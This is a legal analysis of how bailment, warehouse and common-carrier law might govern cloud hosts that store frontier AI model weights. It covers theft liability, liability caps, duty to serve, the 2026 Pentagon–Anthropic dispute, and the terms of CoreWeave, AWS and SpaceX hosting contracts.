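Judge Jasen objected in dissent that conversion requires an intentional act and that nobody had shown one. He would have presumed negligence and kept the $50 limit. His point is fair, because a warehouse that cannot explain a loss may be disorganised. The majority answered that if pleading ignorance preserved the limit, a dishonest warehouse could take the goods, claim to know nothing and pay $50. Such a rule would also "reward those warehouses with the least efficient inventory control procedures". The same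 court restated its rule in *Art Masters Associates, Ltd* (1990), and a New Jersey court followed it in a case about missing whiskey (available on vLex).

Under *I.C.C. Metals*, a warehouse that proves a theft or fire keeps its liability cap, even if the owner goes on to prove that negligence contributed. It is less clear how full the warehouse's explanation must be. The majority required the warehouse to prove only what happened, not that it was free from fault. Yet *Bailment Law in a New York Wonka Warehouse*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes a ruling against a warehouse that blamed a power cut, because the warehouse had not shown that it had protective procedures such as a backup generator. A developer would cite that ruling against a host whose only explanation was that hackers had broken in.

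English law puts more of the burden on the bailee. In *Volcafe Ltd and others v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA* (2018), a cargo claim against a shipping line, the UK Supreme Court treated the carrier as a bailee that had to prove it was not negligent, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Claims*. An English host treated as a bailee would have to prove that its security was not negligent, even after proving that an outsider had stolen the weights. But a developer in England would first have to overcome the rule in *Your Response v Datateam* that nobody can possess an intangible database.

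### When both sides hold a key

The duty to explain depends on the bailee knowing more than the owner, which is less obvious when both can reach the property. In *Veihelmann v. Manufacturers Safe Deposit Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1952), a customer said that $10,000 in cash was missing from her safe-deposit box. The box opened only after the company used its master key, and then only with the customer's key or a duplicate. A file that can be decrypted only with keys from both the developer and the host works in much the same way.

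Four of the seven judges sent the question of negligence to a jury. People had sometimes entered the vault without identification, the company kept no record of visitors, and one employee was usually in charge of more than 1,900 boxes. The three dissenters saw no bailment because the customer had kept some control, and they thought it wrong to presume negligence when the company had no exclusive knowledge of what had happened. The company had conceded that the presumption applied, so the case is weak authority on that point, but it is better authority for treating poor access records as evidence of carelessness.

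The owner's position is worse if the host cannot open the container. Nicholas Ferrara kept 126 boxes in the basement of a Manhattan apartment building, behind his own locks. In 2022 he learned that someone had cut the locks and that much of his property was missing. The building's managing agent passed on a theory that people subletting his apartment had thrown it out, and later mentioned a flood. In the New York County Supreme Court's *Ferrara v Mercer Sq. Owners Corp* (2025), Judge Bluth dismissed his bailment claim because he had never given up exclusive control. Without a bailment there was no presumption of negligence, but Bluth let the ordinary negligence claim go to trial because the building had not shown that it had nothing to do with the loss. A developer that kept the only encryption keys to its weights could expect similar treatment.

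### A copy turns up abroad

Suppose a developer runs a model on infrastructure rented from one host and keeps another copy of the weights in its own offices. A working copy then appears on servers abroad, and neither company can say how the weights got out. Suppose also that a court accepts the host was a bailee.

The developer would first have to prove that it delivered the weights, and then that the host failed to return them. The second point is hard to prove because every file is still there. The best analogy is with damaged goods. New York courts have presumed negligence where a motorboat went into a marina's winter storage in good condition and came back damaged. The developer would argue that the weights were secret when it handed them over and that others could now copy them.

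Unlike the boat at the marina, the weights were in two places, with the host and with the developer. The developer would therefore need evidence that the leaked copy came from the host, such as a match with a version that the host had reformatted for its own chips. Without that evidence, the leak could as easily have come from the developer's offices, and the host would have no special knowledge of how it happened.

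Given that evidence, the host would have to prove what happened, probably from access logs and network records. If it proved that outsiders had broken in, the case would depend on the two questions that the trial judge put to the jury in the New York Appellate Division's *Hodell v. Towers Stores, Inc* (1926): whether there had been a burglary and whether the warehouse's negligence had contributed to it. The developer would have to prove the host's negligence.

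If the host could not explain what happened, the presumption of negligence would probably decide the case, but the liability cap might well still apply. The court in *I.C.C. Metals* inferred conversion from goods that had disappeared, but here nothing has disappeared. A court would have to extend that rule to infer that the host had taken a copy for its own use. That inference would be easier against a host that sells a competing model.

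Under ordinary negligence, the developer would have to prove that the host owed it a duty, that the host was careless, that the carelessness led to the theft, and how much the developer lost. In many states, the economic loss rule could defeat the claim on the question of duty. Causation would be the hardest element to prove. The developer could learn through court-ordered disclosure that the host had left a server unpatched, but that would prove little about causation if the thief might have used a stolen password instead.

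| Law applied | What the developer must prove | What the host must prove | Likely result if nobody learns how the copy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bailment | Delivery, and that the leak came from the host's copy | What actually happened | Developer wins, probably up to the liability cap |
| English bailment | Delivery, and that the leak came from the host's copy | That it took reasonable care | Developer wins unless the host can prove its care |
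| Ordinary negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and loss | Nothing at the outset | Host wins |

### Use, staff and deletion

A bailee also may not use the property for its own purposes. Holt's example, quoted in Alexi's *The second kind of bailment viz commodatum or lending*, was a man who borrows a horse to ride west but rides north instead, and must pay for any accident on that journey. Holt treated pledges similarly, according to an extract from *Coggs v Bernard*. Someone who holds jewels as security for a loan may use them, but must compensate the owner if robbed while doing so.

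This rule would matter for a host that also develops models. If it ran a customer's weights to improve its own system and a thief copied them during that use, it could be liable even if its security had been excellent. The host of a managed model service has permission to run the weights for customers, so its liability under the rule would depend on whether it had gone beyond that permission.

Bailees can also be liable for dishonest staff. In *Morris v CW Martin & Sons* (1965), a woman gave a mink stole to a furrier, who passed it to a cleaning firm, where an employee stole it. The English Court of Appeal held the firm liable even though she had no contract with it. A similar claim could help a developer whose cloud provider rents space from another company, if the developer could show that the other company had possession of the weights or the drives that held them.

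For hosted weights, the custodian's duty to return property would become a duty to delete it. One deletion command might leave copies in backups, caches and drives that technicians had removed for repair. The reasoning in *I.C.C. Metals* supports making the host prove that it destroyed those copies, since only the host has the records. The host could be liable for deleting too early, as CrystalTech allegedly did with TekVet's data. After a suspected theft, it might have to keep copies as evidence even if the developer wanted them deleted.

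### Unpaid bills and insolvency

Section 7-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives warehouses a lien over stored goods, meaning a right to keep them until the owner pays. A warehouse can eventually sell the goods to recover its charges, but it must follow a strict procedure. New York Appellate Digest reports a case in which the sale of a boat counted as conversion because the sellers mailed the required notice without first trying to deliver it in person.

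A lien over weights would be hard to use. The host would first have to lock the developer out, which *Your Response* makes difficult in England, and a developer with another copy would lose little. Selling the weights would expose a trade secret and could give a stranger a dangerous model. An unpaid host has a simpler remedy if its contract lets it stop supplying the computing power that the developer needs every day.

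The greater danger may be the host's own insolvency. Bailed property still belongs to the bailor, so the bailee's creditors ordinarily cannot share in its value. Storing the weights on the host's drives would not make them the host's asset, and a lender with a claim on the servers, such as CoreWeave's lenders, would not gain the right to run the model.

Those rules determine who owns the weights, but they do not keep them secret. If the host files for bankruptcy in the US, the filing automatically halts most attempts to take property from it, so the developer might need the court's permission to recover a drive. Meanwhile, the host could lose its security staff, and lenders could arrange to sell its servers. A developer that had encrypted the stored files and kept the keys would be much safer than one with only a good legal claim.

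### When a liability cap fails

Section 7-204 lets a warehouse cap damages for carelessness, but the owner may ask for a higher cap, for which the warehouse may charge more. The New York Court of Appeals explained in *I.C.C. Metals* that state law had long required warehouses to offer that choice if they wanted to cap damages. A developer could therefore challenge a cap if the host had never offered to accept more liability for a higher price. That challenge would be weak if the two companies' lawyers had negotiated the cap.

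Section 7-204 does not protect a warehouse that converts goods to its own use. New York also refuses to enforce some clauses in cases of gross negligence, which means conduct so reckless that it comes close to deliberate wrongdoing. The leading case is *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), in which a fire-alarm company's dispatcher disregarded signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. The Court of Appeals held that the company could not rely on its contract to escape liability if a jury found gross negligence. By analogy, a host would probably be only negligent if it was slow to install one security update, but it might be grossly negligent if its staff repeatedly dismissed alerts about terabytes leaving its network.

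Even then, a developer might not recover its full loss. In *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litigation* (2020), a dispute over mortgage securities, the same court confined the rule to clauses that excuse a party completely or limit damages to a nominal sum. Municipal's $50 limit was nominal against $100,000 of indium. A cap of several hundred million dollars probably is not nominal, even if the stolen model was worth many times more, so it could still protect a grossly negligent host.

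## Is a cloud provider a common carrier?

Unlike bailment, which depends on who possesses the property, common carriage depends on how a business deals with the public. In principle, it could therefore bind a host whose contract disclaims any custody of the weights. A common carrier must serve anyone who can pay, without unjust discrimination (the duty to serve). A common carrier of goods must also pay for almost any loss that occurs while it holds them, however careful it was (insurer's liability).

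Under a duty to serve, a host could not cut off a frontier developer, or favour a rival developer, without a good reason. Under insurer's liability, a host would have to pay for stolen weights even if its security had been excellent. Courts and legislatures have often imposed the duty to serve without insurer's liability, so an argument for one does not establish the other.

### Where the two duties came from

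In *Coggs v. Bernard*, Chief Justice Holt abandoned the old strict rule for bailees in general but kept it for carriers, who remained liable as insurers of the goods. *The Legal Character Of A Company Working A Telegraph*, a chapter from an old legal treatise, quotes a New York court's explanation that the rule existed "to prevent frauds" and collusion. A carrier alone on the road could arrange a robbery with the thieves and share the proceeds, and the owner of the goods would have no way to prove it. Making the carrier pay either way removed the temptation and the need to prove collusion. The traditional excuses were narrow, chiefly acts of God, such as a lightning strike, and acts of public enemies, which meant a hostile army or pirates but not ordinary robbers.

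The duty to serve also applied to trades other than carriage. In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), a case about government bills stolen from a letter in the London post office, Holt argued that anyone who takes up a public trade must serve the public as far as that trade extends. He gave the example of a blacksmith who refuses to shoe a traveller's horse. An inn could still turn guests away if it was full.

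Lawyers have since relied on three grounds for the duty to serve. The oldest is holding out, meaning that the business offers its service to everyone. In a 1976 case about mobile radio, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, said that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal with a customer and on what terms.

Market power is another ground. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court allowed Illinois to cap the prices of Chicago's grain elevators. Nine firms controlled the fourteen elevators and had agreed on prices among themselves. The third ground is a statute that names the industry, such as those Congress passed for railways in 1887 and for interstate telephone and telegraph companies in 1934.

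*Munn* is a useful comparison for cloud hosts because it concerned grain elevators, which stored other people's property. Illinois regulated their prices and required the largest ones to accept grain without discrimination, but courts held them liable for lost grain only if they had failed to take reasonable care.

### The telegraph

Telegraph companies are the closest precedent for cloud providers because they handled information for anyone who paid. In 1887 Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer, sent his agent in Kansas a coded telegram to report that he had bought wool. Western Union's staff changed the code word "bay" to "buy", so the agent bought a large quantity of wool, and Primrose claimed losses of more than $20,000.

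In *Primrose v. Western Union Tel. Co.* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the liability limit printed on Western Union's telegram form. The company was liable for mistakes only up to the price of the message, unless the sender paid 50% more to have it repeated back for checking. Primrose had not paid for the repetition, so he recovered $1.15.

Justice Gray wrote that telegraph companies were "bound to serve all customers alike, without discrimination", but that they were not common carriers and did not share a carrier's liability for loss. He reasoned that a carrier takes possession of goods that have a value of their own, while a telegraph company receives a message and sends on its content. He also wrote that nobody could embezzle a message and that usually only the sender knew its importance.

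*The Legal Character Of A Company Working A Telegraph* also quotes a more practical reason that a Maryland court had given earlier. The court reasoned that a carrier sees immediately what happens to its goods, whereas a telegraph company cannot watch the whole length of its wires. It called the telegraph company a bailee.

Courts enforced the duty to serve. In *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Call Publishing Company* (1901), a Nebraska newspaper complained that it paid more than a rival for the same news service. Western Union argued that no law governed its interstate prices because Congress had not passed one. The Supreme Court disagreed and held the company liable, though a price difference that reflected a real difference in service would have been lawful.

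The liability rule for telegraph companies was less settled. The Ninth Circuit's *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Cook* (1894) applied a California code under which they were not common carriers but owed more than ordinary care. An 1893 Michigan law barred telegraph companies from limiting liability for their own negligence, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1910. Congress extended federal regulation to telegraph companies the same year, and in 1919 the Court held that the federal law had displaced the states' rules, which made the *Primrose* limit valid again. Legislatures could therefore choose how much liability went with the duty to serve.

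| Business | Duty to serve without unjust discrimination | Liability for loss |
|---|---|---|
| Railway carrying goods under the old common law | Yes | Almost that of an insurer |
| Chicago grain elevator after 1871 | Yes, by state law | Reasonable care |
| Telegraph company after *Primrose* | Yes | Negligence, up to a limit in the contract |
| US cloud provider in 2026 | No general duty | Mostly a matter of contract |

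### Should a host insure the weights?

Gray's reasons fit model weights less well than telegrams. Weights are very valuable to anyone who has them, and a thief can copy them. The host also knows that the files are valuable, unlike the clerk who handled Primrose's code words. The *Primrose* limit on damages rested partly on the clerk's ignorance, so a developer could argue that its host knowingly accepted the risk.

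A court would have little basis for treating the host as an insurer of the weights, liable for their loss even without negligence. The host moves files between its storage and its chips only as part of storing and running them, and American law does not make warehouses insurers of the goods they store. Carriers were also held to insurer's liability on the assumption that they had sole charge of the goods, whereas a developer usually shares access to the weights with its host. Even then, a carrier was not liable for losses the shipper had caused, so if the weights were stolen, the two companies would still have to argue over whose credentials the thief had used.

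The strongest argument for insurer's liability is the old suspicion that carriers collude with thieves, which is most plausible where the host sells a rival model and the developer cannot see the access logs. But the New York bailment rule, under which a warehouse must explain a loss, already addresses much of that concern at lower cost. Insurer's liability is also hard to price because the price depends on the size of the possible loss. A railway could ask a shipper to declare a crate's value, but there is no agreed way to value exclusive control of a frontier model.

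If cloud providers were common carriers, a host that lost weights to a foreign intelligence service would claim the traditional excuse that a public enemy had taken them. Courts have usually reserved that excuse for war or piracy, so the host's liability might oddly depend on whether the two countries were at war. A contract that names the attackers the host must be able to withstand would serve a developer better.

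### Must a host serve every developer?

Part of the cloud business looks like a public trade, since anyone with a payment card can open an account with a large provider and rent a server within minutes at a published price. In the largest deals, however, a developer and its host negotiate for months over chips, electricity, buildings and sometimes shares. Under the D.C. Circuit's 1976 test, such case-by-case bargaining counts against common carriage. The same company could hold itself out to the public for small accounts and still deal privately with frontier developers.

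The best-known American dispute over refusal to host concerned Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. It had about 15 million accounts, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on Eric Goldman's blog. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had told Parler several times that its users' posts broke AWS's rules, and it suspended the site days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules but said it was working on the problem. It asked a federal court to order AWS to host it again.

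In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington denied Parler's request for reinstatement by AWS. She found that Parler was unlikely to succeed and rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host "the kind of abusive, violent content at issue in this case" (quoted in Legal IT Insider, *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*).

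*Parler* shows what a customer lacks when a cloud provider has no duty to serve, but the court did not decide whether a provider could have one. Parler sued for antitrust violations, breach of contract and interference with its business, and did not argue that AWS was a common carrier. The ruling was also preliminary. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle*, reported that the company could continue its suit. Parler later dropped that suit and started another in state court.

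Parler's contract claim against AWS was weak because AWS's terms gave it broad rights to suspend a customer. Parler had a basic web page running on a Russian-owned service within days and was back online within weeks. A frontier developer would find it much harder to switch providers, because copying the weights takes hours but finding thousands of suitable chips could take months.

Federal regulators probably cannot impose a duty to serve on cloud providers under existing law. A 2024 Federal Communications Commission order classed internet access providers as common carriers, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in January 2025 in *In re MCP No. 185*. The court held that internet access is an "information service", which the commission may not regulate as common carriage.

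The statute defines an information service as the offering of a capability for, among other things, storing and processing information via telecommunications. That definition fits cloud hosting more closely than internet access, and even the 2024 order did not cover hosting or data storage. However, the Sixth Circuit was interpreting a statute, which Congress can amend.

### Proposals to regulate the cloud as a utility

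Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, argue for such a change in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe AI as a stack of industries, from chips through cloud computing to models and applications, several of which have only a few firms. They would apply tools from the law of railways, telephones and electricity, including rules against discriminating between customers and limits on owning businesses at several levels of the stack. They also support public provision of computing power.

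The case for treating cloud providers as common carriers is strongest where a host competes with its customers, as Google and SpaceX do with Anthropic. During a chip shortage, such a host could give its own model the newest equipment, or offer its rival capacity late and at a higher price, without ever refusing service. A non-discrimination rule would address these practices.

Common carrier status would not prevent a host from looking at a competitor's weights. Separating cloud hosting from model development might, because the host would then have no model to improve. Structural separation is therefore the part of the proposal most relevant to custody.

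In *Common Carriage's Domain* (2018), Christopher Yoo, a law professor sceptical of common carriage regulation, lists conditions under which it works: a commodity product, a simple interface, stable technology, a fully built network, and steady demand and market shares. He was writing about internet access, which he thought was a poor fit.

Basic file storage might meet several of his conditions, but computing for frontier models meets almost none. Hosts build the capacity to order, each generation of chips changes the design of the buildings, and demand exceeds supply. A regulator deciding whether Google had treated Anthropic fairly would have no standard service or price to compare with Anthropic's deal.

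The largest developers also need less protection than Parler did. Anthropic already uses many hosts, and a host that has built a campus for one tenant loses a lot of money if the tenant leaves. A duty to serve would matter more to a smaller developer with one supplier, though making it easier to switch providers might help that developer as much as a right to stay. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching, but it does not ensure that the new host has spare chips.

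### Serving everyone and refusing some

A duty to serve every customer would prevent a host from refusing dangerous ones. It therefore seems to conflict with the customer checks that export law already requires, and with the proposal by Heim and colleagues that hosts police their customers.

The history of common carriage makes the conflict look more manageable. In *Deplatforming* (2023), Sitaraman shows that American carriers and utilities never had an absolute duty to serve, and that legislatures, regulators and courts decided when these companies could exclude people, businesses or content. Airlines, for instance, are common carriers, but US law requires them to refuse passengers who will not consent to a search.

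The rule for gambling over telephone lines is a more detailed model. When a law enforcement agency notifies a telephone company in writing that a customer is using a line for illegal gambling, the company must end the service after giving the customer reasonable notice. The company is not liable to the customer for complying, and the customer can challenge the decision in court. The company does not have to judge the customer's guilt, and it cannot cut off gamblers simply because it dislikes them.

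Disputes over dangerous cargo are closer to the case of frontier weights. Several railways tried to stop carrying spent nuclear fuel as common carriers, arguing that it was too dangerous. The Sixth Circuit ruled against them in *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad v. ICC* (1979), because federal agencies had set safety standards for the cargo and a carrier could not use its own view of the risk to refuse a shipper who met them.

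Under that approach, a company hosting AI models could refuse a developer that failed a public safety standard but not one that passed it. The nuclear standards already existed, however. Without an equivalent for frontier models, a duty to serve would require hosts to run models that no independent body had judged safe enough. A lawmaker who wanted both duties would therefore have to settle the grounds for refusal before imposing the duty to serve.

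A host would also need to be able to act quickly, because if a thief appeared to control a developer's account, waiting for a hearing could give the thief time to take the weights. Carriers could generally interrupt service in an emergency, and a rule for hosts could allow a short suspension followed by an explanation and a prompt review. The host could suspend service without deleting the weights or denying the developer a copy, which was the harm that TekVet, the cattle-monitoring company, alleged against its web host.

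### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government pressured hosts to drop a frontier developer. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

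On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google are defence contractors that also host and invest in Anthropic, so Hegseth's order as written would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said such a ban would be "a death blow". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the language "flatly illegal" in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

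The formal notice Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). The large hosts adopted much the same reading within two days.

A CNN report carried by the Missouri television station KQ2 quoted Microsoft as saying that its lawyers had studied the designation and that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Department of War. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported that Google also understood it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Amazon kept Claude available to other customers and offered to help military customers move to alternatives on AWS. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* lists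 the services involved, including Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and notes that the assurances came through spokespeople.

Hosting companies kept signing deals with Anthropic. Amazon did so in April and SpaceX in May. On May 1 the Pentagon announced AI contracts with AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and three other companies, but not Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The threat to make contractors choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not been carried out against the largest of them.

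In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity, which Lin called a "secondary boycott". She rejected the government's argument that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. On her reading, companies that did business with both the Pentagon and Anthropic were violating the order until she blocked it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had therefore relied on their lawyers' judgment for almost four weeks without a court's protection.

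The hosts' custody of the model was also relevant to the evidence. The government had suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access the deployed model, because its role ended when it delivered a copy to the department or a contractor. Cloud providers and the department tested each new version before use. A host can thus protect the customer from the developer by keeping the developer away from a delivered copy. Bailment focuses on the owner, so it does not capture this duty.

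The Pentagon had also excluded Claude from its supply chain under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on that exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (September 25, 2026). Judge Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether it would perform.

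The Act lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and bar subcontractors from using that supplier for the agency's work. It does not apply to a host's other customers, so Claude can stay on Bedrock and Vertex AI despite the ruling. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, called the decision troubling for contractors because it widened what can count as a supply-chain risk.

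On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling remained in force in the meantime.

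Under a duty to serve, the hosts could have told the Pentagon in February that the law required them to keep serving Anthropic until someone produced a valid order, and Anthropic could have sued any host that cut off its service. Without that duty, Claude stayed available because three companies judged that keeping it was lawful and worth the risk. Amazon and Google also had large investments in Anthropic to protect. A smaller developer whose host owned none of its shares and earned far more from the military might have lost its service before any judge could rule.

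A duty to serve would not have prevented a lawful exclusion such as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld, or protected a host from quiet retaliation. Lin noted that the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban by declining future contracts with companies that ignored it. A host obliged to serve an unpopular developer would bear the loss of those contracts unless the law also restrained the government.

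## What do current hosting contracts promise?

A host's duties to a developer come mainly from the contract between them. Most of these contracts are private, but CoreWeave has filed redacted versions of two of its own with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Meta signed one in December 2023, and OpenAI signed the other in May 2025. New York law governs both, so the New York rulings on warehouses and liability caps would matter in a dispute. AWS publishes the standard terms that customers accept when they open an account, although the largest developers have probably negotiated better ones.

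### CoreWeave's duty of care to OpenAI

The published text of CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI does not mention model weights, but they count as "Processed Customer Data", a term that covers any file OpenAI uploads, creates or stores on the servers.

CoreWeave must protect this data at least as rigorously as it protects its own data and other customers'. A host that was careless with all data could meet that requirement, so the agreement adds two minimums: a list of security standards in an exhibit that CoreWeave did not publish, and the standards that recognised bodies set for similar cloud services, such as SOC 2 and ISO. Auditors for those recognised standards check for sound general practice, not the ability to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

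OpenAI can ask CoreWeave for stricter security. Unless the request is technically or commercially impracticable, CoreWeave must meet it once the two companies agree on an order under which OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. Like Western Union's customers, OpenAI can pay extra for more care, but the published terms do not raise the limit on damages in return.

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave makes OpenAI solely responsible for securing its own software and data, except to the extent that CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the security standards. If a thief signs in with an OpenAI engineer's password and copies the weights, OpenAI bears the loss unless a failure by CoreWeave contributed. OpenAI would probably also bear the loss if nobody could tell how the weights got out, because it would have to prove that CoreWeave breached the standards, whereas a New York warehouse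 would have to explain the loss of goods it stored.

Meta has less protection on this point, because its agreement with CoreWeave says CoreWeave is not liable for data lost through the actions of anyone using Meta's account or passwords, "whether authorized or not". The published clause makes no exception for cases where CoreWeave's own weak security helped the intruder.

OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, as long as it gives CoreWeave the results and keeps them confidential. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval before it subcontracts any important part of the service to an outside company. Because CoreWeave is liable for what its subcontractors do, OpenAI can pursue it without having to prove which company in a chain of contractors had possession, as it would in a claim like the one in *Morris v CW Martin & Sons*.

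### Access to the weights

Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may not access, intercept, use or share OpenAI's data unless the law compels it to, in which case it must first give OpenAI written notice. It also may not copy the data for others, reverse-engineer it or create anything derived from it. Those bans would matter most with a host that sold a competing model. They don't apply to development work that the two companies agree on, but CoreWeave redacted part of that exception.

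Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave also has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the data for material that is subject to particular legal requirements, so it could not check whether the stored files included, say, an export-controlled model unless a law required it to. It may still collect statistics, such as those on uptime, capacity use and security events, if nobody could use them to discover the data. Meta's agreement, signed seventeen months earlier, removes only the obligation to assess the data, not the right.

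A host could cite these restrictions as evidence that it never possessed the weights and so was not a bailee. OpenAI could reply that a warehouse possesses a sealed crate even if it has no right to open it. The security clause supports OpenAI's argument a little, because it refers to customer data and systems "in the possession of" CoreWeave.

### Reporting a theft

After learning of a security incident, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI in writing "without undue delay" and within a period that CoreWeave redacted. OpenAI must report an incident to CoreWeave within 72 hours. CoreWeave must also cooperate in the investigation, preserve records and other evidence, and carry out a plan to prevent another incident. The records partly make up for the lack of a presumption of negligence, because OpenAI could use them to show how a thief got in.

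The published terms define an incident as unauthorised access to confidential information or unauthorised entry to certain subcontractors' facilities. They would not require CoreWeave to warn OpenAI if intruders reached CoreWeave's management network but left no sign of having touched OpenAI's files. OpenAI might badly want a warning then, while it could still move its weights or change its passwords. The unpublished security standards may cover such cases.

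CoreWeave must report incidents to Meta "immediately" and within a redacted deadline. It may not discuss an incident with third parties, including "relevant regulators and supervisory authorities", without Meta's written approval, unless data-protection rules require a statement. If a law compels it to make a statement anyway, it must send Meta a copy.

Another clause lets CoreWeave disclose information to a government body when that is necessary to investigate credible security risks to its own network. CoreWeave could therefore make legally required reports and arguably some others. But if its staff learned that thieves had copied Meta's weights, and CoreWeave's own systems were no longer at risk, they apparently could not volunteer a warning to a government agency.

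Such a restriction makes sense for personal data, because the company that collected the data usually has the legal duty to tell the people affected. But when weights are stolen, it lets the company with the most to lose from publicity decide whether the public is warned. OpenAI's agreement has no equivalent ban on statements about incidents, but CoreWeave would still need OpenAI's consent to disclose confidential information voluntarily.

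### Suspension and unlawful use

CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only if an order from law enforcement or a court expressly requires it, a regulator that oversees CoreWeave makes a binding demand, both companies have agreed to an outage, an event beyond CoreWeave's control occurs, OpenAI has not paid its bills, or OpenAI requests a suspension for security reasons. For most of these suspensions, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately and use its best efforts to restore the service.

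If CoreWeave's staff noticed terabytes of data leaving through an OpenAI account, they would have to take steps to limit the harm in consultation with OpenAI. However, the published terms give them no clear right to shut down the account on their own. If a thief controlled the account and CoreWeave could not reach anyone at OpenAI, the weights could be stolen before anyone acted.

CoreWeave's agreement with Meta lets the host suspend service temporarily, at its "sole discretion", for emergency maintenance, for the security of its own or its suppliers' systems, or when a government demand requires it. These terms would give CoreWeave more freedom to stop a theft, as long as the theft also endangered its network. The standard terms of AWS (2026) go further and allow immediate suspension on notice if a customer's activity "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". Of these hosts,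 only AWS has an express right to act purely to protect outsiders.

Unusually, CoreWeave also may not terminate the agreement if OpenAI uses the servers unlawfully or violates CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy. CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers the cost of certain claims that third parties bring against CoreWeave. The indemnity does not stop the unlawful use, and it has no effect if nobody sues.

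OpenAI had good reason to want this term, since a mistaken judgment by its host could take a service with many millions of users offline. But the term would also prevent CoreWeave from enforcing rules against OpenAI as Heim and colleagues propose, unless a court or regulator intervened. The contract therefore removes a possible safeguard for the public, who had no part in negotiating it.

The terms also differ in how easily a host could cut off a customer under political pressure like that which the Pentagon put on Anthropic's hosts. AWS's standard terms let it terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so a request could be enough. CoreWeave needs a binding demand from an agency with authority over it, or an order that expressly requires suspension, and it must help OpenAI challenge such an order if OpenAI wishes. A public announcement like Hegseth's would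 probably not qualify. Anthropic's terms with Amazon during that dispute are not public.

### Leaving a host

A developer that leaves a host needs time to move its service and some assurance that no copies remain. CoreWeave has promised OpenAI a "zero retention policy", but the details are in unpublished security standards. If CoreWeave terminates the agreement, it must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before it sells or transfers the servers. Meta can ask CoreWeave to delete Meta's data, but CoreWeave may first keep the data for a recovery period, the length of which CoreWeave redacted.

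Under its standard terms, AWS leaves a customer's files in place for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but the customer can retrieve them only if it has paid everything it owes. This right to withhold files resembles a warehouse's lien without the power of sale. The terms do not set a deadline for deleting the files after the 30 days.

Some hosts also make copies as part of the service. In the 2005 hosting agreement behind *Fog Cap Acceptance, Inc. et al v. Verizon Communications, Inc. et al*, the telecoms company MCI promised a software start-up daily and weekly backups of everything on its four servers. For a frontier developer, each backup would be another copy of the weights to protect and eventually destroy.

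If either side ends the agreement between CoreWeave and OpenAI, CoreWeave must generally keep the service running for a transition period as long as OpenAI pays. Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX is easier for either company to leave. In *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors reported that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which is expected in December. Either company may cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. On a personal blog, Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's May filing, which included the 90-day right without any initial period.

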